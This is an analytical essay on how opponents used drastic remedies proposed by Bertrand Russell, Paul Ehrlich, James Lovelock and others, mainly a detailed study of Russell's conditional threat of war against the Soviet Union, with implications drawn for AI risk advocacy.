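# Drastic proposals by nuclear, population and climate campaigners: how opponents used them, and what follows for AI risk advocacy

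## What is a drastic proposal, and how can opponents use one?

Since the Second World War, some people who warned of nuclear war, overpopulation or climate change have proposed remedies that shocked their contemporaries, such as threatening atomic war, imposing compulsory limits on births and suspending democracy. Opponents kept quoting these proposals for decades, and some now quote them against people who warn about artificial intelligence.

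The nuclear precedent is a proposal by Bertrand Russell (1872–1970), the British philosopher who had opposed the First World War. Until 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. Russell wanted the West to use that advantage to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy, by threatening war if necessary. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, counted more than a dozen speeches and articles in which Russell discussed Russia and war between 1945 and 1948. After both powers had tested hydrogen bombs, Russell tried to mediate between them and then campaigned against the bomb.

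Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who died in March 2026, is the main figure in the population debate. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and called for population control in the United States, "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". The book sold more than two million copies, according to The Conversation. Ehrlich became the first president of Zero Population Growth, an advocacy group in Washington. India ran a mass sterilisation campaign in 1976 and 1977, and China began its one-child policy around 1980.

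In the climate debate, James Lovelock, the British scientist who devised the Gaia hypothesis of a self-regulating Earth, told the Guardian in March 2010 that "it may be necessary to put democracy on hold for a while." openDemocracy reprinted the remark along with his comparison to democracies at war. The protest group Extinction Rebellion later demanded that Britain cut its net carbon emissions to zero by 2025, through a wartime-scale mobilisation overseen by a citizens' assembly. In May 2019, after a week and a half of protests in London, Parliament passed a nonbinding motion declaring a climate emergency (DW, *British Parliament declares 'climate emergency'*, 2019).

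AI risk advocates argue publicly that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity and that governments should act on this risk. They range from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton and Bengio among the first signatories of a call to ban superintelligence. Yudkowsky wrote in Time in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. Critics compare AI risk advocates with the earlier campaigners because they too forecast catastrophe and some of them also propose force. *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (Pessimists Archive, 2023) compared Yudkowsky with Ehrlich in the same week as the Time article.

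### What makes a proposal drastic

A drastic proposal is a remedy that would breach a strong norm, such as the norm against starting wars, forcing sterilisation or suspending ordinary politics. Cost and ambition do not make a remedy drastic by themselves. Ehrlich wanted luxury taxes on cribs and nappies, which many parents would have hated, but these were not drastic because a legislature can pass them like any other tax. Population control becomes coercive when the state limits births by compulsion, or by penalties heavy enough to remove real choice, so a high enough crib tax could in principle be coercive.

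By the same standard, net zero by 2025 was an extreme timetable but breached no such norm. Extinction Rebellion came nearer to a breach when it refused to "hand further power to our politicians" and wanted a new body to oversee the change. That demand is an example of climate emergency rhetoric, which presents climate change as an immediate emergency and calls for measures outside normal politics. The call to ban superintelligence is milder still, since governments prohibit technologies fairly often. Its signatories want the ban to stay in place until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in", as quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

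The norm in question governs what people can decently advocate in public, and officials may break it in private. Perkins notes that between 1946 and 1950 the Pentagon drew up secret plans for surprise nuclear attacks on the Soviet Union. Yet in 1950 the authors of NSC 68, a central American strategy paper, wrote that preventive war was "generally unacceptable to Americans", a passage that Blitz quotes in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*

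Writers on Russell often mix up three terms. A preventive war is one that a state starts, though no attack is imminent, because it expects a worse war later. A pre-emptive strike aims to forestall an attack that the striker believes is imminent. A conditional threat of war is a declaration that war will follow unless the other side accepts stated terms. Nigel Lawson, later Chancellor of the Exchequer, heard Russell speak at Westminster School in November 1948 and recalled him advocating a "pre-emptive nuclear strike". The Soviet Union had no atomic bomb at the time, and the attack Lawson described would have been preventive.

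### Four kinds of statement

An advocate can raise a drastic remedy in four ways, and each commits the advocate to something quite different. Suppose a campaigner warns that fish stocks are collapsing, and the remedy is for the navy to sink trawlers.

- A recommendation: "The navy should start sinking trawlers this month."
- A conditional threat: "Sign the quota treaty by June, or our navy will sink your trawlers."
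- An option listed but not endorsed: "Governments could buy out the boats, patrol the grounds or sink trawlers; we favour buying them out."
- An exaggeration for effect: "Somebody should torpedo the lot of them."

Blitz cites the mathematician John von Neumann as someone who simply recommended an attack. Von Neumann reportedly said of bombing the Soviet Union, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Nothing the Soviet government did could have satisfied him, whereas Russell named terms for it to meet. Blitz compares a prosecutor who wants an execution and asks for the death penalty after a guilty verdict with a police officer who mentions the death penalty before the trial to get a confession. Blitz thinks Russell resembled the officer.

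The analogy works less well if the officer expects the suspect to stay silent. Perkins therefore distinguishes two versions of conditional advocacy. Both hold that the West ought to wage war unless the Soviets agree to international controls, but one adds that the Soviets will probably agree and the other that they will probably refuse. Only someone who expects a refusal is backing a policy that he thinks will lead directly to war. Perkins calls both versions forms of preventive war, while Blitz keeps that name for the unconditional kind. In a later reply to Blitz, Perkins wrote that he did not much care about the label so long as readers understood the content. The label still matters to a critic, because "Russell advocated preventive war" is true under Perkins's definition and false under Blitz's.

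Ehrlich's "compulsion if voluntary methods fail" is probably best read as a fallback recommendation, though it fits neither category neatly. It has a condition, but the condition was the failure of a policy, and he was not bargaining with an adversary who could accept terms. How much the condition softens the proposal depends on how likely he thought voluntary methods were to work, and Population Connection's *The response to Paul Ehrlich's death* concedes that he expected them to fail.

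The clearest dispute over a listed option came in July 2009, when the American broadcaster Glenn Beck said that John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, had "proposed forcing abortions and putting sterilants in the drinking water". Farley (2009), in *Glenn Beck claims science czar John Holdren proposed forced abortions*, went back to the source, a textbook of some thousand pages that Holdren had written with Paul and Anne Ehrlich in 1977. The three authors had described such measures in a survey of possible policies and had called milder methods "a far better choice". Farley rated Beck's claim "Pants on Fire". Still, the authors had also written that some countries "may ultimately have to resort to" coercion if birth rates did not fall, so they kept the option alive while declining to endorse it. (Beck has since joined the other side of a similar argument: Hardin names him among the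 first signatories of the superintelligence statement.)

Ehrlich's earlier book has a more awkward passage on the same idea. The Institute for Family Studies, in *Ehrlich's life is over*, lists adding sterilants to the American water supply among the actions he advocated there. That overstates his support, since he presented it as a plan his colleagues often mentioned and set it aside as technically unavailable and politically hopeless. But he did more than mention the idea, because he also asked for government research that might lead to mass sterilising agents.

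Exaggeration is the hardest of the four for an outsider to identify. Ehrlich asked whether Americans would slaughter their dogs and cats so that the pet food could go to starving people in Asia. He predicted that they would behave selfishly, and the surrounding text makes fairly clear that he was dramatising a moral choice. A reader who saw only the question, quoted in a newspaper, would have much less evidence of that.

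### Five uses an opponent can make

An opponent can quote the remedy without its conditions. Lawson, recalling 1948, omitted Russell's clause "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in", as Nicholas Griffin, the editor of Russell's letters, pointed out in The Economist. Lawson answered that Russell had expected the policy to persist. That reply is reasonable as far as it goes, because omitting a condition badly distorts the view of a speaker who thought the remedy would never be needed, but much less so if the speaker expected to need it. Opponents can also replace a word with a stronger one. openDemocracy's text has Lovelock asking for a "more authoritative" world, followed by "sic", while the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Gaia's creator in The Guardian* has "authoritarian" in its headline. Lovelock may well have meant that, but the headline removed the doubt. Climate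 sceptics quickly took up the interview. Diski noticed in *Too Stupid* that a Daily Mail blog and a site called Climate Realists were "already all over it".

Opponents can also attribute the statement to the whole movement. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that no single text unifies the AI safety community, so they treat Yudkowsky as its "central figure". This is a real difficulty, because critics need a specific person or text to argue with. Whether the attribution is fair depends on the speaker's standing and on how colleagues responded. Ehrlich led Zero Population Growth, so the group could hardly disown him. Now called Population Connection, it accepts that his openness to coercion "certainly deserves criticism". Opponents can also hold a movement responsible for a government's actions. According to The Conversation, abuses under the one-child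 policy allowed American conservatives to cast all population programmes in a bad light.

Opponents may go further and use a proposed remedy to cast doubt on the problem itself. Listeners who cannot check the science have to judge the scientist in some other way, and they can learn something about a scientist's judgement from the remedies he proposes, even though a cruel remedy for famine is no evidence about harvests. Psychologists call the tendency to doubt a problem because one dislikes the remedy attached to it "solution aversion". Holdren's critics made a related argument, that people should hesitate over his warnings about climate because he had once warned of grave danger from overpopulation. Farley dismissed Beck's claim but thought this argument "a matter for reasoned debate".

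Opponents who allege inconsistency are attacking the person. Russell was a famous pacifist who had talked of war, and he made matters worse by denying it. In 1959 a BBC interviewer asked whether he had advocated preventive war against communism, and he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it" (reprinted in The Spectator, 1996). Blitz answers the point about pacifism well, arguing that Russell had always allowed for exceptional wars. His answer on the denials is weaker, and he grants that Russell's later mistakes in remembering encouraged the view that Russell had something to hide.

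Finally, opponents can cite a statement to win a vote, pass a law or cut funding. In November 1950 the Cambridge University Labour Club resolved that Russell's views on "the desirability of a preventive war" were incompatible with his presidency of the club. Bone reports that the vote was 28 to 8 and that 50 of the club's 422 members attended. The students' wording left out all of Russell's conditions.

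### How to tell whether a use did damage

When opponents quote a statement to attack a campaign, this shows that they found it useful, but it may not have hurt the campaign. Showing that it did requires a measurable change in opinion, membership, money or law, and some reason to rule out other causes. That reason might be a decision-maker's own explanation, a comparison with a similar group that never faced the statement, or an experiment in which researchers show the statement to only some participants.

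The Cambridge resolution meets this test, though only for a very small effect. The students gave Russell's statements as their reason, so those statements almost certainly caused the vote, but 28 students censuring one man is weak evidence about support for controlling atomic weapons.

The decline of the American population movement was a much larger change, and its cause is less certain. The historian writing in The Conversation thinks *The Population Bomb* may have harmed the movement. He also points to the growth of the anti-abortion movement after *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, economists who saw advantages in dense populations, a rise in immigration that exposed white liberals to charges of racism, and new worries about ageing societies. Several of these would have hurt the movement even if Ehrlich had never mentioned compulsion. The historian also lists China's coercion, which was a government's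 act rather than a campaigner's proposal.

Changes in a group's own language can mislead in the same way. A later version of Extinction Rebellion's demands, *Our Demands*, asks for action "now" and gives no year for net zero. An opponent might present this as a retreat under criticism, but the group could just as easily have dropped its 2025 date because that year was getting close.

A fair count must also include gains. In 2019 Parliament passed a motion the protesters wanted, though the timing alone cannot prove that they caused it. Social scientists use the term "radical flank effect" for a rise or fall in support for a movement's moderates caused by its radicals.

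Harm to people is separate from harm to a cause. The Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb* traces the roots of India's sterilisation campaign to a chapter of Ehrlich's book, while Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, makes the looser claim that his emphasis on population "influenced oppressive policies". If either is right, the people officials sterilised were harmed, whether or not Zero Population Growth was. Establishing either claim would take evidence of what Indian officials read and why they acted.

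### Drastic remedies and failed predictions

Ehrlich put his famine forecast and his call for compulsion in the same one-page prologue, and critics have linked them ever since. Demsas (2026) writes in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* that the mass starvation never came but the policies Ehrlich advocated did. The Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn't* discusses the bet on resource prices that he lost to the economist Julian Simon, then turns immediately to mass sterilisation. Population Connection, unusually, treats the coercion and the failed predictions as separate charges.

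A false forecast and an immoral remedy are separate charges because they rest on different grounds. A dated forecast fails if the event has not happened by that date. The Institute for Family Studies puts famine deaths in the 1970s at under 4 million, against the hundreds of millions that Ehrlich expected. Forced sterilisation would have been open to moral objection even if the famines had arrived on schedule. But an advocate who justifies a terrible remedy by predicting a worse catastrophe loses that justification when the catastrophe does not come. Ehrlich partly anticipated this problem in a last chapter called "What If I'm Wrong?", where he offered a version of Pascal's wager. He argued that if he was mistaken, people would still be "better fed, better housed, and happier", and could always have more children later. That is a fair defence of contraception and farm aid, but it does not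 justify sterilising people by force to avert a famine that never happened.

This makes it hard to judge from Ehrlich's case how much drastic remedies alone damage a campaigner's standing, because any damage could have come from his forecast. Russell's case is somewhat more useful, because the complaint against him is mostly about his remedy.

Some critics of AI warnings cite past failed forecasts, some cite drastic proposals, and Pessimists Archive cites both. Recht's *The Doom Franchise* (2026) compares AI forecasts with Ehrlich's but leaves out sterilisation. So does *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), an Issues & Insights editorial about Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic whose warning went viral that September (Fortune, 2026). The editorial opens by quoting Coxon as saying "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade", above a line of Ehrlich's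 about 100 to 200 million people starving each year. Further down, it quotes Coxon's post, in which he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could" do so. Coxon was reporting other people's belief about what could happen, whereas Ehrlich said flatly what would happen, and the world's survival to 2030 would not by itself prove the belief Coxon reported false.

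## Did Bertrand Russell advocate preventive war against the Soviet Union?

Russell thought the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons, and should carry out the threat if it refused. He never publicly called for the West to attack without first offering terms. Whether his position counts as advocating preventive war depends partly on how the term is defined and partly on how he expected the Soviet government to respond. He was more pessimistic about that response in his private letters than in his speeches.

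### The American monopoly and the Baruch Plan

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted four years. Many people had expected it to last far longer. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, predicted that the Soviets would not have the bomb before 1965, if ever. Russell told the House of Lords in November 1945 that they would have one "within a few years". In *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, Lackey (1984) harshly criticises much of what Russell proposed in this period, but calls the success of his forecasts remarkable.

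In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international agency would control the sources of atomic energy in every country and carry out inspections. Baruch took the basic scheme from an earlier American report by a commission under David Lilienthal, and added a rule that no country could veto decisions about the production and use of uranium. Blitz (2000), in *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism*, thinks this rule attracted Russell, who saw it as a first step towards world government, and repelled the Soviets, who saw it as an American ploy to undermine their sovereignty.

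The Soviet government rejected the plan. Albert Einstein thought the plan was sensible and carefully worked out, but he could see why the Soviets had refused. Its demands on them took effect at once, while the Americans would hand over their bombs only when they judged the time suitable. He also thought the Soviets feared that so many Western inspectors would destabilise the country. Russell was harsher, writing in 1947 that the Soviet leaders expected to be able to win an atomic war within a few years and were playing for time.

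### Russell's argument

In a pamphlet of 1947, *Towards World Government*, Russell called his case "as simple and as unescapable as a mathematical demonstration". Stripped down, it has four premises:

1. If nobody stops it, the atomic arms race will end in a war that ruins civilisation.
2. Only a world government with a monopoly of the most powerful weapons can prevent that war.
3. The Soviet Union is blocking the first step, which is international control of atomic energy.
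4. A threat of war can make it give way, but only while the West alone has the bomb.

Russell reached the first premise within days of Hiroshima, in *The Atomic Bomb* (Russell, 1945), which he was still writing when he learned that a second bomb had fallen on Nagasaki. He predicted that a war with atomic weapons on both sides would wipe out every large city and leave small farming communities living "as they did in the Dark Ages".

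The second premise dates back to at least 1915, when Russell wrote that wars would end once a central world government could enforce obedience. He wanted this government to deal only with international security, so a socialist country could stay socialist. The third premise rested in large part on an analogy with the 1930s. Russell had supported appeasing Germany, had come to think he was wrong, and did not want to repeat the mistake with Stalin.

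The fourth premise also appears in the August 1945 article. Russell wrote that the United States could use its temporary superiority to impose disarmament on every country outside its own alliance, and "if one or two wars were necessary, they would be brief". He feared that American respect for international justice would rule this out. The premise implies a deadline, because the threat would lose its force once the Soviets had a bomb. It also implies that if the Soviets were going to refuse anyway, an early war was better than a late one. Russell openly accepted this in his pamphlet, where the eighth of ten propositions was that any war would be less destructive if it came soon.

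### What he said in public and what he wrote in private

On 1 September 1945 Russell wrote to a close friend, Gamel Brenan, that the only thing that could save the world was for America to make war on Russia within two years and establish a world empire by means of the atomic bomb. He added that he "should not dream of advocating" this and that it would not happen. The letter was private and mentioned no terms that the Soviets could accept to avoid war. It is the closest he came to wishing for an unconditional attack.

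Seven weeks later he published "Humanity's Last Chance" in Cavalcade, a popular British magazine. He wanted the United States to lead a confederation of nations and invite the Soviet Union to join. If the Soviets still refused after "time for mature consideration", the conditions for a justified war would be met. Lackey complained that the article never states those conditions. Perkins went back and found them: a state refuses to join and cannot be persuaded peacefully, the war can be won without complete exhaustion, the world government is democratic, and its purpose is to make later wars less likely. Russell also wrote that "a casus belli would not be difficult to find." That sentence is awkward for his defenders, because someone who only wanted the Soviets to comply would not need to look for a pretext for war.

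Russell thought the article important enough to send an advance copy to the Prime Minister, Clement Attlee, with a note pleading "the overwhelming importance of the matter". McMaster University's online catalogue of his letters includes the note as *BRACERS Record Detail for 56847*. Yet near the end of the article he admitted that his plan was utopian, since the United States would also have to surrender sovereignty. He offered a more modest scheme in which America kept its monopoly and protected any country that joined its alliance and made no bombs. Perkins sees this as anticipating NATO by four years.

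By 1947 Russell could point to the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan. On 3 December he gave a public speech to the Royal Empire Society in London, with reporters present. He imagined an alliance strong enough to tell Russia, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". He was "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce". If it did not, he thought the world might survive the war and come out of it with a single government, provided the alliance acted soon.

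The writer and former diplomat Harold Nicolson was in the audience. In *Marginal Comment*, Nicolson (1947) reports that Russell ruled out world government by consent, because the great powers would veto it, and by compulsion, because that would mean a third world war. Russell settled on a union of right-minded nations. Nicolson agreed with him until he proposed that this union deliver an ultimatum, which brought compulsion back as the last resort and shocked some of the "good liberals present". N.Z.P.A.'s press report, *Single World Authority Only Possible Means of Preventing Atomic War*, agrees with Nicolson on the essentials. It has Russell saying that the alliance must be willing to coerce a recalcitrant minority, "if necessary even by war itself". Both accounts present war as conditional and treat the threat as serious.

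Nine days before that address, Russell had written to Einstein that the only hope for peace was to frighten Russia, and that this hope was "a slender one". That is hard to reconcile with telling an audience that Russia would probably acquiesce. Perhaps his mood changed from week to week, or he was more hopeful in front of an audience than in letters.

Russell's public optimism faded in 1948. After the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia that February, he repeated in the New Leader the call for a threat, but gave "no opinion" on whether the Soviets would comply. In April he listed six possible futures in the magazine Horizon. His first choice was a lasting division of the world into two spheres, and his second was a war soon that America would win. He wrote that he expected war because he did not believe anyone could persuade the Russians that they would lose it.

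On 5 May Russell wrote privately to Walter Marseille, a psychiatrist in Berkeley who had proposed compulsory inspection of the Soviet Union. The full text is in *BRACERS Record Detail for 85852*. Russell told Marseille that their proposals were in effect the same, since forced inspection would legally be an act of war. He wrote that professional strategists had told him over the past year that atomic bombs could not yet stop the Red Army from overrunning Western Europe, that the next two years were the most dangerous, and that the West would be better placed in a few years, when Russia would still have no bomb. He expected that an invasion would lead to almost all educated Western Europeans being sent to labour camps and would set the region back by centuries. He thought war would be worthwhile "even at such a price". He added, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war", though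 he hoped he was wrong.

Blitz attributes the letter's tone partly to the Soviet blockade of Berlin, which he places a few weeks earlier. This explanation is fairly weak, because Russell does not mention Berlin in the letter and the full crisis started only in late June, although the Soviets had begun interfering with traffic into the city by the end of March. A better point in Russell's favour is that he was not calling for immediate war. He thought waiting would be an "immeasurable boon" if it let the West hold its lines in Germany and Italy.

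The talk that made the most trouble for him came on 20 November 1948 at Westminster School in London, before an audience of school students. A journal printed it the following January, so it counts as public. In the body of the talk Russell recommended strengthening the Western alliance until the Russians saw that they "can't make war successfully". He mentioned no ultimatum. Then someone asked what chance Britain had of surviving another war. He answered that if Russia kept up its aggressive policy there were three alternatives:

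- war before Russia had atomic bombs, ending fairly swiftly in a Western victory;
- war after Russia had them, ending in a Western victory after "frightful carnage";
- submission.

He dismissed submission as unthinkable and said the choice between the other two seemed clear. He had the condition set in italics in the printed version of the talk.

Blitz argues that readers have forgotten a fourth outcome, in which the Soviets change course and accept controls without a war. Russell had described this outcome earlier in the talk and preferred it to the others. Blitz's point is fair, and a question about surviving a war naturally gets an answer about wars. But even with the fourth outcome, the list omits the possibility that Soviet policy would persist and both sides would have the bomb without fighting each other.

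Russell returned to the threat in the New Leader of 3 September 1949, urging the West to insist on international control while it could, "even to the point of war, if necessary". The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb five days earlier, but the West did not yet know.

### Perkins, Lackey and Blitz on what this amounts to

Perkins sorts Russell's statements by whether Russell expected the Soviets to agree. He argues that until the end of 1947, Russell publicly held that the West should fight unless the Soviets agreed, and that they probably would. During 1948 Russell lost that confidence and mostly stopped proposing an ultimatum. He combined the ultimatum with an expectation of refusal only in the letter to Marseille, a position Perkins calls "harsh and morally offensive, if not indefensible". The division is useful, though the letter to Einstein suggests that Russell had private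 doubts before his public policy changed.

In 1984 Lackey attacked the distinction between conditional and unconditional advocacy by arguing that the Cavalcade ultimatum required the Soviet Union to give up its national sovereignty. If no state would accept the terms, attaching them to a call for war hardly changes the call. Perkins replied that Russell wanted the Soviets to give up only the right to arm and make war, and would have left their form of government alone. Perkins is right about the terms. But Russell thought it utopian to expect the United States to surrender its sovereignty voluntarily, and he was asking Stalin to do the same under threat. Lackey's objection is therefore strong against the Cavalcade article, but weaker against the demand for atomic inspection alone, which would have required much less of the Soviets.

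Lackey (1996), in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, then denied that Russell's expectations could excuse him. He imagines a serial killer, Jones, who has resolved to murder the next girl he meets in a pink polka-dot dress and thinks he has a five per cent chance of meeting one. Smith has made the same resolution but thinks the chance is ten per cent. Lackey finds them equally wicked because he judges them by what they have resolved to do.

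Jones's resolution is not a threat, because nobody knows about it, so nobody can avoid him by dressing differently, and he is not trying to change what anyone wears. Russell wanted the Soviets to hear the terms and meet them. Lackey makes a better argument later. He says that the real chance of war matters more than the chance Russell believed in, and that Russell had very little information about how the Soviets would react. Perkins, in *Russell and Preventive War*, answers that utilitarians separate the rightness of an act from the blame its author deserves. I see no conflict between these points. Russell's honest belief that the Soviets would yield makes him less blameworthy, but it would not have given a government a reason to take his advice.

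Blitz reserves "preventive war" for an attack made without first offering terms, and describes Russell's position as a proposal to threaten war if Russia did not accept the Baruch Plan. Perkins objected that this makes the proposal sound too mild, as if a refusal could lead to nothing worse than another threat. In *Reply to Ray Perkins on Russell's Conditional Threat of War*, Blitz agreed to tidy the wording but kept "threaten to wage war", because he thought a government should decide again before it actually fights, since circumstances may have changed. He compared Russell's position to the American ultimatum to the Taliban in 2001, which they could in theory have met, and contrasted it with the invasion of Iraq in 2003, which no Iraqi concession would have stopped.

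The comparison shows a real difference between the two policies, but Russell's own words leave little room for reconsidering war if the Soviets refused. He wanted the alliance to say "we shall go to war with you", and he later told the BBC that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called." A Western attack after a Soviet refusal would have been preventive war, since no Soviet attack was imminent. Perkins's description, that Russell advocated preventive war conditionally, therefore seems the most accurate of the three. "Russell advocated preventive war" leaves out the terms he offered, and "Russell only advocated a threat" leaves out what he wanted to happen if the threat failed.

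### When does a threat reduce the expected harm?

The philosopher R. M. Hare argued that it can be right to threaten what it would be wrong to do, if the threat is likely enough to work. Blitz applies this to Russell with a table of four outcomes, based on whether the West makes a threat and whether war follows. He gives no figures, so the ones below are invented, with peace as a loss of 0 and a war between two nuclear powers as a loss of 100.

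| | No war | War |
|---|---|---|
| **No threat** | The two sides coexist (chance 50%, loss 0) | They fight later, both with atomic bombs (chance 50%, loss 100) |
| **Threat** | The Soviets accept the terms (chance 70%, loss 0) | They refuse and the West attacks early (chance 30%, loss 30) |

The expected loss in each row is the sum of each chance multiplied by its loss. It is 0.5 × 100 = 50 without a threat and 0.3 × 30 = 9 with one. On these figures the threat is clearly the better policy. Russell made roughly this case in public, arguing that the Soviets would probably yield and that, if they did not, the war would be short.

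Blitz says a threat by the West is justified only if the hope of peace outweighs the risk of war with the threat, and the risk outweighs the hope without it. That is stricter than necessary, since a threat can be the lesser evil even when the risk outweighs the hope in both cases. It is enough to compare the expected losses with and without a threat, and these change a good deal with the assumptions.

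| Assumptions | Chance of refusal | Loss in an early war | Expected loss with threat | Expected loss without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short war, Soviets likely to agree | 30% | 30 | 9 | 50 |
| Costly war, Soviets likely to agree | 30% | 80 | 24 | 50 |
| Costly war, Soviets likely to refuse | 90% | 80 | 72 | 50 |
| The same, but a later war is certain | 90% | 80 | 72 | 100 |

If the early war brings a loss of 80, because the Red Army reaches the Channel before the bombs take effect, the threat lowers the expected loss only if the chance of refusal is below 62.5 per cent (50 divided by 80). Once the Soviets have refused, the West can fight, at a loss of 80, or back down, which might worsen relations and raise the chance of a later war from 50 to 60 per cent, for an expected loss of 60. Either is worse than the expected loss of 50 it faced before making the threat.

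If the early war is short and its losses are low, the calculation still favours Russell's policy even if the Soviets refuse, because the West would lose 30 by fighting and 50 by doing nothing. But an attack without warning would also mean a loss of 30, so it too would be better than doing nothing. Anyone who accepts Russell's public premises and becomes certain that the Soviets will refuse therefore has no reason, within the calculation, to object to attacking at once. Russell's hope that the Soviets would agree kept his policy from leading to that conclusion, so Perkins is right to care about it, even though Blitz treats it as secondary.

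The letter to Marseille fits the lower half of the table, because Russell expected both a ruinous war and a Soviet refusal and still thought war worthwhile. Given those expectations, the threat makes sense only if a later war is very likely (above 72 per cent on these figures) or if Soviet domination would be about as bad as a war. Russell believed something close to both. The seventh proposition in his pamphlet was that if diplomatic pressure failed, "war, sooner or later, is inevitable". This also weakens Blitz's argument that Russell could not have favoured preventive war because he saw history as contingent and did not believe in inevitable wars.

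### Einstein, Kennan and von Neumann

Einstein also wanted a world government, and he was not an absolute pacifist. He would have allowed force against an enemy who pursued the destruction of life as an end in itself, but he did not think the Soviet Union was such an enemy. In November 1947 he proposed inviting the Russians into a world government, without threatening them. If they declined, it would be built without them, but still with the aim of bringing them in later. Einstein offered to have a committee of atomic scientists reprint one of Russell's articles if Russell would change several passages, and warned that one of those passages would increase the danger of preventive war, "which already haunts many people here". Russell refused. He thought it "useless to make any attempt whatever to conciliate Russia".

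Blitz defends Russell here, arguing that states had accepted international bodies only after major wars and that Einstein's plan postponed the hardest problem. He is probably right about the plan's chances of producing a world government. But Russell's ultimatum could have started a war if it failed, while a failed invitation like Einstein's would have left the West about where it started.

The American diplomat George Kennan agreed with Russell that the Soviet Union was expansionist but disagreed about threatening it. In his 1947 article proposing "containment", he argued that the West could hold its lines patiently because Soviet leaders believed history was on their side and so were in no hurry. Kennan warned against "threats or blustering", because a government that cares about its prestige may find that it "cannot afford to yield" to a public threat even when yielding would be sensible.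 He advised making demands in a way that let the Soviets comply without humiliation. Blitz thinks Russell should have answered this argument, but notes that Russell did not appear to know Kennan's work.

Kennan's warning is hard to reconcile with a point Lackey makes. Russell was proposing what the strategist Thomas Schelling called compellence, a threat meant to make an opponent do something. Lackey suspects that Stalin would have believed such a threat only if the American president had committed himself to it publicly and irrevocably. But the more public the commitment, the more humiliating it would have been for Stalin to give in. Russell needed both a credible threat and Soviet acceptance, and making the threat more credible might have made acceptance less likely.

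Von Neumann's reported call to bomb the Soviet Union at once comes from a Life magazine article, "Passing of a Great Mind", so the evidence is second-hand. In *Prisoner's Dilemma*, William Poundstone sees only a difference of degree between von Neumann and Russell. The invented figures partly support this view, because the two policies have the same expected loss if Soviet refusal is certain. But for most of this period Russell did not publicly say that refusal was certain, and a 70 per cent chance of settling the matter without killing anyone would make that difference very large.

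### The weakest premises

Russell was right that the American monopoly would be short, which many better-informed people got wrong, but he was much less reliable about what the United States could do with it. By Lackey's figures, the American stockpile grew from two bombs in 1945 to nine in 1946 and thirteen in 1947, and held at most fifty in 1948. In exercises in 1947, nearly half of the American strategic bomber force failed to take off. In a mock night raid on Dayton, Ohio, in 1948, not one bomber completed its mission as planned. The Harmon report, an official American study from 1949, concluded that even a hundred accurately placed bombs would not stop the Red Army from moving west. Lackey thinks an attack in 1948 would have killed great numbers of Russians and then led to a Soviet occupation of Western Europe, and he suspects that the ultimatum alone might have brought on the occupation.

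Russell could not have known the size of the stockpile, because it was a closely kept secret. But by May 1948 he knew that strategists he called "the best experts" did not think atomic bombs could save Western Europe. That November, when someone at Westminster asked why he expected the war to be short, he replied that "some people who knew" had told him the bombs would very quickly defeat the Russian war effort. These views are compatible if Russia first overruns Europe and then collapses. But a student who heard him predict a swift Western victory would not have guessed that he privately expected the war to destroy Western Europe's civilisation.

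The second premise also has a gap. Russell needed the confederation to be a legitimate world authority, so that a war to enlarge it would be a kind of policing, but its members would have been one side in the dispute. Russell defined aggression as any act of war that the international authority had not sanctioned. Blitz observes that, under this definition, an American-led attack to impose atomic control would not count as aggression. Nicolson left the Royal Empire Society worrying about this problem. He wrote that no tribunal existed to decide which nations were the good ones, and that the question came down to "a simple 'we' and a simple 'they'".

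I think Russell's weakest premise was that a later war was close to inevitable. The Soviets refused the Baruch Plan and built their bomb, no world government was formed, and the two powers did not go to war with each other. This does not prove that the risk was small, since the world may have been lucky, but Russell needed much more than a serious risk to justify the war he described to Marseille. He had also considered this outcome in Horizon, where the third possibility he listed was a world divided as it once was between Christendom and Islam, with "occasional minor conflicts" at the edges. He wanted this future most but judged it unlikely.

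## How did Russell's critics use his statements?

Most of the criticism was about one answer Russell gave at Westminster School on Saturday 20 November 1948. The Observer reported it on its front page the next morning under the headline "Fight Before Russia Finds Atom Bomb", and on Monday the Communist Daily Worker ran "Earl Russell Calls for Atom War" (both headlines are given in Perkins). Reynolds News, a left-wing Sunday paper, quoted Russell as saying that the West must either fight Russia "before she has the atom bomb" or "lie down and let them govern us". Its editorial called him a "Prophet of Despair".

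### What the newspapers left out

Blitz compared the Reynolds sentence with the typescript of the talk and with the text that a journal printed two months later, and found it in neither. Reynolds News dropped the question about Britain's chances in another war, the condition that Russia persist in its aggressive policy, and one of Russell's three alternatives, a late war fought after Russia had the bomb. Omitting the late war changed the argument most, because it left only two options, so refusing to attack Russia soon meant choosing to surrender.

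The paper did have some basis for its account. In the printed text, Russell imagines the West telling the Russians to "come in and govern us", and earlier in the talk he says that the Western alliance "must impose itself upon the whole world". Perkins argues that he meant a display of strength followed by about thirty years of re-education, but a listener could easily have taken it to mean conquest. The printed answer is also a third-person summary, so it does not establish his exact words. Blitz notes that the condition was in the typescript before Russell italicised it, so he probably did say it, but the audience could not have known about the italics.

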